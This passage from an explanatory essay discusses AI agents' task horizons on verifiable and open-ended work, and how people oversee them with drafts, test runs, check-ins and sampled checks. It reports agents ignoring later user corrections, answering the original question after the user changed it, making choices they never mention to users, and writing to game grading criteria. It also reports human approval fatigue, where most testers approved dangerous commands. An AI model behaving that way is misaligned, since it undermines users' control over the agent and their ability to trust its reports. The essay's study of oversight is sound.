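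Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on September 1. These are about four times the earlier ratios of 33 and 41 because they also include how far each company's model trails the best one available. The earlier ratios are therefore a better guide to how far real work differs from a test.

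Naam's article lists three objections from critics: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. A like-for-like comparison mostly answers the second objection. The third could matter a lot, as METR's curve shows.

Suppose a share $m$ of the tasks fails whatever their length, because the agent lacks access to a file, say, or because the request left out a fact that nobody could guess. The success rate becomes

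$$P(t) = \frac{1-m}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is now the 50% horizon on the other tasks. With a $T_{50}$ of 40 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86, the 80% horizon shrinks very quickly as $m$ grows:

| Share of tasks that fail at any length | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours |
| 10% | 3.6 hours |
| 15% | 1.6 hours |
| 19% | 15 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

If 15% of tasks are lost from the start, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 19% are lost, it has to succeed at almost 99% of the rest, which it can do only if those tasks are very short. A 19% loss would by itself reduce the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time from eight hours to about 15 minutes, close to the gap that Naam found for OpenAI. The same agent would still complete 65% of eight-hour tasks.

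The calculation shows that an 80% horizon of a few minutes is compatible with agents doing a lot of long work successfully. The figure alone therefore can't distinguish agents that are bad at long tasks from agents that often get bad requests. The calculation doesn't show that impossible tasks caused the low figure, and it explains nothing if the companies had already removed those tasks from their data. Agents could resolve some bad requests by asking a question. In LHAW, many tasks that agents could never finish with a detail missing became possible once they could ask for it.

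Another reason for caution is that both companies' figures fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that METR's tasks barely differ in difficulty. If real work is similar, a small change in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

The companies may also measure task length differently from METR, which times people who are new to a project. If the companies count the time of employees who know the project well, and a newcomer would need three times as long, a 16-minute job at OpenAI would be a 48-minute task on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would fall to 11.

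Even with generous corrections, some gap probably remains, since OpenAI itself reports weaker results on real work. Naam's evidence on growth may be more important than the ratios. From June to October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. A fixed share of impossible tasks can make a horizon much shorter, but it doesn't explain slow progress as easily. But four months is a short period, and people tend to hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

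### A widening gap or a constant lag

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on those abilities. The chasm is one reason to expect this, because when no program can check the work, people have to decide whether it is good enough to use. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and, Newsroom America reports, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

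Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, however, expects AI to keep improving at tasks that are harder to check. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Models have also improved faster since about the start of 2026 on a test of research taste, which asks them to design efficient experiments.

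Todd's explanation is that tasks are checkable to different degrees. The usual training methods still work, but more slowly, when feedback is slow or rough, and some of what a model learns from checkable tasks carries over to less checkable ones. The result on METR's evaluation-design task, which moved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, fits this view.

Naam and Todd can both be right about the current gap. If horizons on verifiable tasks double every 3.6 months, Naam's ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress, and his ratio of 41 is about 19 months, which is roughly the lag Todd describes. If both kinds of work improve at that rate, the lag and the ratio stay constant while the difference in hours grows tenfold every year, so the gap can fairly be described as either constant or widening.

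Naam and Todd can't both be right about what comes next. If real-work horizons grow more slowly, as Naam's figures from June to October suggest, the lag gets longer. Todd's examples don't settle this because most are tests, and a test needs some way of scoring the work, which favours open-ended tasks that can be scored reasonably well. Todd also acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, and a good literature review needs at least the first two.

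### What else differs between the two kinds of task

The proofs and Epoch's test support the conclusion that agents can now manage length and large specifications when a program can check the work. An agent, or a team of them, can run for days, keep track of thousands of dependent pieces and deliver a correct result. It is harder to establish that open-endedness is the only remaining obstacle, because well-specified and open-ended tasks differ in more than whether a rule can decide success.

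Well-specified and open-ended tasks differ in how easily models can be trained on them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can supply the reward automatically. When a model chooses a research direction, there is no such reward, or it comes months later. Models may do badly at such work because they have had less useful practice, and they could improve with more of it even if the task remained just as hard to specify.

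Results also depend on how the work is graded. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. Agents therefore do better on well-specified tasks partly because the grading is more lenient. METR would probably have measured shorter horizons on its software tasks if it had graded them the way Epoch did.

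The graders' expertise also matters. METR's and Epoch's staff judged work in their own specialities and for their own use, and noticed faults that an outsider would have missed. Someone who asks for a review of a subject they don't know well may be happier with the result than Epoch's staff would be, and less likely to notice what is missing.

These tests also don't show how agents perform when the goal is unsettled. The work was open-ended, but before the agent began, the people at Epoch presumably knew fairly well what a good piece of their own work looks like, even if they couldn't turn that into a rule. Agents might do worse when a user finds out what they want by reading the result, since even if an agent guesses perfectly what the user wants, the user may later want something else. Agents might also do better, because a user without firm expectations can be pleased by several different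 results.

The proofs and LMCA show that length is neither sufficient nor necessary for agents to fail, since agents succeed at some very long tasks and fall behind at some very short ones. These results can't show whether length makes judgment harder, so that an agent that judges a single paragraph fairly well loses that ability over a four-hour run.

HORIZON lengthens tasks while keeping their goals fixed, and LHAW removes information from tasks of roughly the same length. An experiment on how the features interact would have to vary all three on the same piece of work. The literature review, for example, could cover 10 papers or 300, come with two instructions or forty, and have themes that the user has already chosen or has yet to choose, which makes eight versions. One model would do all eight, and the same readers would grade them. If the drop in quality from all three features together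 were larger than the sum of the separate drops, the features would be making one another worse.

Such an experiment would take a lot of people's time because someone has to read each review to judge it, which is also why the work is hard to delegate. With 30 runs of each version and 20 minutes to read each review, grading alone would take 80 hours. The versions with open themes would also need users who hadn't made up their minds, and a new user for nearly every run, because reading one review would help them decide.

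## Correcting course with drafts, test runs and check-ins

Someone has to judge open-ended work, but they can start before the agent finishes. Petridis and colleagues propose three ways to do this. The agent can show a rough draft of the result, do a small test run of the whole job, or stop to check in when it reaches a milestone or finds something ambiguous. Petridis and colleagues did not build or test any of them, so the evidence comes from studies of similar tools.

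### Rough drafts

A rough draft can be a sketch of the whole result or a finished sample of one part. For the literature review, the agent might write a bulleted list of themes, which shows the user what the review would cover and lets them cross out a theme. It might instead write a single polished paragraph, which shows how deep the review would go and in what tone. The agent has to pick the kind that fits the decision the user needs to make, because a polished paragraph won't help them decide whether the whole review should be about catching bad work.

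Drafts are quick to read. In the earlier preprint example, a wrong guess wasted 120 minutes of the user's time, so a list that takes five minutes to read is worth having if it prevents such a mistake more than once in 24 reviews. Knowing when to draft is harder. An agent that lists themes before it has read much is mostly guessing, and the user may approve a theme that the papers can't support. After 20 papers the list is better informed, but a poor first search may already have shaped it.

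Many research tools show their searches as they run, but a draft can show more clearly whether the work fits what a particular user needs. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of research tasks that were identical except for one relevant fact about the user. AI judges then marked which of the two users each search and each final report suited. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every pair differed in the expected direction, searches scored 0.15 and reports 0.83. Among 28 readable pairs whose searches showed no difference, 27 had reports that differed as expected.

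When an agent wrote a draft along the way, its recommendations often kept the same direction even after heavy rewriting. A user who wants to know whether the work suits them will therefore probably learn more from a draft than from a list of searches. However, the judges could not give a clear reading for more than a third of the report pairs, so the scores describe only the clearer cases.

An agent can't reliably choose between drafts on the user's behalf. *DRACULA* (2026), a collection of feedback on research agents' intermediate steps, found that people with the same question chose different steps because of goals they had not stated. Models' predictions of a person's choices improved most when the models had all of that person's earlier choices, but a new user has none.

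### Fixing on the first idea

A draft can also make the user fixate on the first idea they see. A user given a list of five themes may merge two and rename one without considering a quite different list. David Jansson and Steven Smith described this effect in *Design Fixation* (1991), where engineers who saw an example before designing something copied its features, including its flaws, more often than those who saw none. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the agent point out alternatives in comments on its draft.

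Showing several drafts at once may work better than showing one at a time. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (2010), Dow and colleagues had 33 people design web advertisements. Everyone made the same number of prototypes, but some got feedback after each one and others got it on several at a time. The second group made more varied designs, and their final advertisements drew more clicks. The participants were making the designs themselves, so the result is only suggestive for someone who reads an agent's drafts. The drafts also have to differ in substance, and three from the same agent may differ only in wording.

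### Test runs

In a test run, the agent does every stage of the job on a small scale. For the review, it might search, choose five papers, work out themes and write an outline. The user sees how the agent works and what problems it runs into, such as a library it can't access.

Test runs help because people recognise faults more easily than they foresee them. A user can recognise a fault by comparing what the agent did with what they expected, without having to imagine everything that could go wrong and guess what will. A user who would never think to write "work out themes before the outline" may notice immediately that the agent skipped that step. Test runs also help with knowledge that people can't put into words. For example, a researcher who can't say what makes a paper thin can still object when the agent picks one.

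People can only recognise a fault they can see, and nothing in an outline shows that a branch of the literature is missing.

A small run can also miss rare problems. If a problem affects a share $f$ of the papers, the chance of meeting it in a test run with $k$ randomly chosen papers is

$$P(\text{seen}) = 1-(1-f)^k$$

With five papers, the user has an 83% chance of seeing a problem that affects 30% of the literature, as preprints might, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that affects 2%. The agent can improve these odds by deliberately picking awkward papers, such as a preprint, a paywalled paper and one in another language.

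Some problems appear only at full size. Five papers form 10 pairs that could contradict each other, and 60 papers form 1,770. The agents in HORIZON managed short tasks but broke down as the same kind of task grew, so success on a small version is little evidence of success on a large one. A clean test run is good evidence about access, the order of the steps and the form of the result, but weak evidence about whether the agent will keep its facts consistent for four hours.

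For a 60-paper review, the agent does about a twelfth of the reading in the test run. Checking a test run takes the user more effort than checking a draft, because they have to follow the process as well as read the result.

### Check-ins

Petridis and colleagues suggest that the agent propose check-ins before it starts the real job, and that the user choose among them. The check-ins would come at milestones, such as a finished outline, or at ambiguities, such as when the agent finds several relevant preprints.

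The agent can prepare for the user's decision while it waits, for example by sketching the review's argument once with the preprints and once without them. Comparing two sketches is easier than answering an abstract question, and it can help users who have no view yet to form one. Checking in does interrupt users and makes them get back into a job they had stopped thinking about, and the agent may lose time waiting.

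Many research tools don't offer check-ins. Participants in a study for *InterDeepResearch* (2026) had to wait for the finished report before they could give feedback, and each follow-up started another long run. They wanted to pause the work, change its priorities and add requirements.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, tested a tool with which a researcher and an agent share a plan. The agent proposes a list of steps inside the researcher's project document. The researcher can edit the steps, assign each one to the agent or to themselves, and correct the output of one step before the next step uses it. Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on open questions from their own projects. They also tried an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes, which participants divided as follows:

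| Activity | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output without changing it | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Correcting output (in Cocoa, also doing steps themselves) | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Planning | 17.4% | 21.5% |

The difference in planning time could be due to chance. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5) and no harder to use. But the extra control didn't lead to results they found more useful, at least within 25 minutes. They rated the usefulness of the results at 3.5 for both.

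Participants changed their plans after seeing partial results, as people with unsettled goals need to. One was looking for studies of practical applications when the agent suggested search terms that the participant hadn't expected and so couldn't have included in the first plan. The participant liked them, deleted a couple and used the rest to widen the search.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested whether help from a user improves an agent's results. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research tool that lets people edit an agent's plan, interrupt the agent and answer its questions. An agent based on GPT-4o attempted 162 questions that call for web browsing, code or reading files. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question.

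The agent improved while asking for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also commented on its plans before work began and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Each question also had one correct answer, which a literature review doesn't have.

A correction during a check-in doesn't always take effect. In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for several errands at once. Many edited the plan to add personal preferences, but the agent sometimes ignored changes they made later. One participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

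*SteerSearch* (2026) identifies a related failure in research agents, called answer-target anchoring. After a user changes the question midway, the agent gathers evidence for the new question but still answers the old one. In the literature review, the user might ask for a focus on catching bad work, see the agent search for papers on quality control, and still receive a general survey. Special training improved two models by about 14 percentage points on average. With agents that haven't had such training, the user should check that the next draft reflects the correction, even if the searches do.

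### Human attention as the limit

All these methods take up the user's attention, and agents can produce work faster than people can read it. Several participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues wanted check-ins partly to slow the AI down so they could keep up.

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for research. The agents' runs lasted from a few minutes to over 19 hours, and the interviewees typically took between half an hour and three hours to make sense of the results. One researcher spent 30 minutes to an hour understanding the results of runs that took 5 to 30 minutes.

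This limits how many agents one person can supervise, a number that management researchers call the span of control. If each agent needs a half-hour check-in every 4.5 hours, as in the earlier example, nine agents would take up all of a person's time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that switching between jobs and checking long chains of reasoning make people less reliable at spotting errors.

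One framework, proposed without testing, recommends that agents doing very uncertain work ask a person for help when a problem arises rather than at fixed checkpoints. This takes less of people's attention, but it depends on the agent noticing the problem. Adding check-ins at a few fixed milestones gives the user a chance to catch what the agent misses.

### When approval becomes routine

People pay less attention when an agent asks too often. Coding agents have commonly asked permission before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the resulting loss of attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless.

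Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have tired sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and a person who has had good reason to say yes 50 times is likely to say yes again.

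People seem to review plans more carefully than permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of the requests. Plans may simply need changing more often, but they also give users something to have an opinion about. It makes sense to leave most of the dangerous commands, such as deleting files, to an automated check and to save people's attention for outlines and themes, because a program can't determine whether the user wants a chapter on payment schemes.

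*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The paper distinguishes three kinds of oversight. A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as "nothing sends without a human". A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request needs an answer while the agent is working. Users were generally content with gates and records, which took none of their time during the run. They complained about requests when the agent asked about something they had already approved or in a place where they couldn't answer.

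The agent gave users what they cared about in 68% of posts about getting things done, but in only 29% of posts about the work of supervising it. These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the posts and people may write about supervision mainly when it annoys them.

For the literature review, a gate could require the agent to get approval before emailing anyone. A record could list every paper the agent excluded and why. The user could then limit requests to the few choices that would change the whole review. Participants in the Magentic-UI study made similar distinctions. Several wanted to approve payments, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Two preferred to get several questions at once.

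The user can also choose when to check in. *Calm Agent* (2026) describes a design that lets people who are busy with something else visit the task to inspect it or revise its goal. The agent's requests for attention take them to the same place.

### Judging the finished result

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed wait until the agent has finished before checking the result. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

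After a long unsupervised run, the agent's decisions are hard to find. Suh and colleagues imagine a researcher who returns in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports. At five minutes each, the reports would take nearly 14 hours to read. Overnight, the agent narrowed six families of AI models to two and adopted a scoring rule that discarded partly correct answers. The researcher needs to know about these choices to interpret the findings, but asking the agent helps only if they know what to ask about.

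Their tool, Atlas, draws the run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. Fourteen researchers reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took much less effort than a standard chat workspace. These are self-reports, and people can feel that they understand a run they have misread. Automated monitors may also help. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether they can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to its user.

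Users can often find a common fault by checking a random sample of the work. Suppose the review cites 60 papers and misdescribes six. A user who checks 10 citations at random, which takes about an hour, has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six. Checking 20 raises the chance to 92%. If only one citation is wrong, checking 20 gives a one-in-three chance of finding it.

The sample should be random because people tend to check what already looks wrong, as several participants in the Magentic-UI study did. Another participant noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust it.

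To estimate how many papers a review missed, the user needs a list of relevant papers from another source, because checking the review's citations can't reveal papers the agent never found. If a colleague independently names 20 relevant papers and the review cites 15 of them, the review probably covers about three-quarters of the relevant literature. If it cites 60 relevant papers in total, it has missed about 20. An estimate based on 20 names is rough, and it will be too high if the colleague and the agent both found the best-known papers.

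Themes need graded criteria, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how well each theme compares crowd workers with AI agents. The best time to write them is after a draft and before the finished text. Before the draft, the user may not know what matters. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed that people worked out their criteria for grading a model's outputs partly by grading them. After the finished text arrives, the user may adjust the criteria to suit it. An agent that sees the criteria may also write just to score well on them, so the user could withhold one or two.

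Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting any task that is too subjective to check into smaller parts until each part has a precise test. This works for citations and quotations, but splitting the choice of themes only produces smaller judgments, which have no precise test however small they get. They also acknowledge that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to say what they value and give repeated feedback.

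A user who has spent hours on the drafts can no longer judge them neutrally, so independent reviewers help. If two people score the review separately and both find the same theme weak, the agent should probably fix it. If they disagree, it may be a matter of taste, and the user has to decide. An AI reviewer is cheaper, but the models in Epoch AI's test preferred their own work to better work by people. A model from another company may be less biased, though it could miss some of the same problems.

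Expert time is the main cost. If reviewers' scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scores has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Going from one reviewer to four therefore halves the error but quadruples the expert hours. If each expert needs two hours, four need eight in total, twice as long as the agent spent on the review. Programs should check the citations first, and the user should look at a sample, so that the experts read only a version that has passed both checks.

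### From railway tracks to a compass

Petridis and colleagues hypothesize that users will begin with detailed instructions (the railway tracks) and move towards broad aims (the compass) as drafts, test runs and check-ins build trust. Their study couldn't test this because each participant wrote for the AI only once.

Data on Claude Code support part of the idea. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This change in supervision may not extend to how they write instructions. The data also compare users with different amounts of experience,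 and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it well before reaching 750 sessions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to the hypothesis. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they mostly set the direction and left the method to Claude. A prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. Experts therefore hand over more work at a time, but probably not by giving vaguer instructions, because the AI model that rated expertise did so partly by how precisely people framed their directions.

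By contrast, participants who tried Cocoa kept more of the work for themselves in a field trial than in the lab. In the lab, most gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it would do. Seven of them then used it for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading, developing arguments and forming the core ideas. Feng and colleagues think this was partly because they knew the agent better and had more time. People may trust an agent and still want to do the work they care about most.

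Instructions can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. As the goal becomes settled during a project, the user has more to specify, so instructions may get more detailed even while trust grows. Across projects, prompts may get shorter because the user has moved standing rules into a file like CLAUDE.md, or because a newer model needs less explanation.

A good test would follow the same people for several months, on comparable projects and with the same model. Researchers would count everything the agent reads, including saved files, and measure whether the share of instructions that are about methods falls. To find out whether drafts and check-ins cause any change, researchers could randomly assign some users to work with them and others to work without them.

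They would also need to know whether the trust is deserved. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to an agent's real abilities. Some users could work with a weaker agent whose drafts look just as good but whose finished reviews contain more mistakes. If those users loosen their instructions as quickly as everyone else, the drafts make people comfortable but don't help them tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one.
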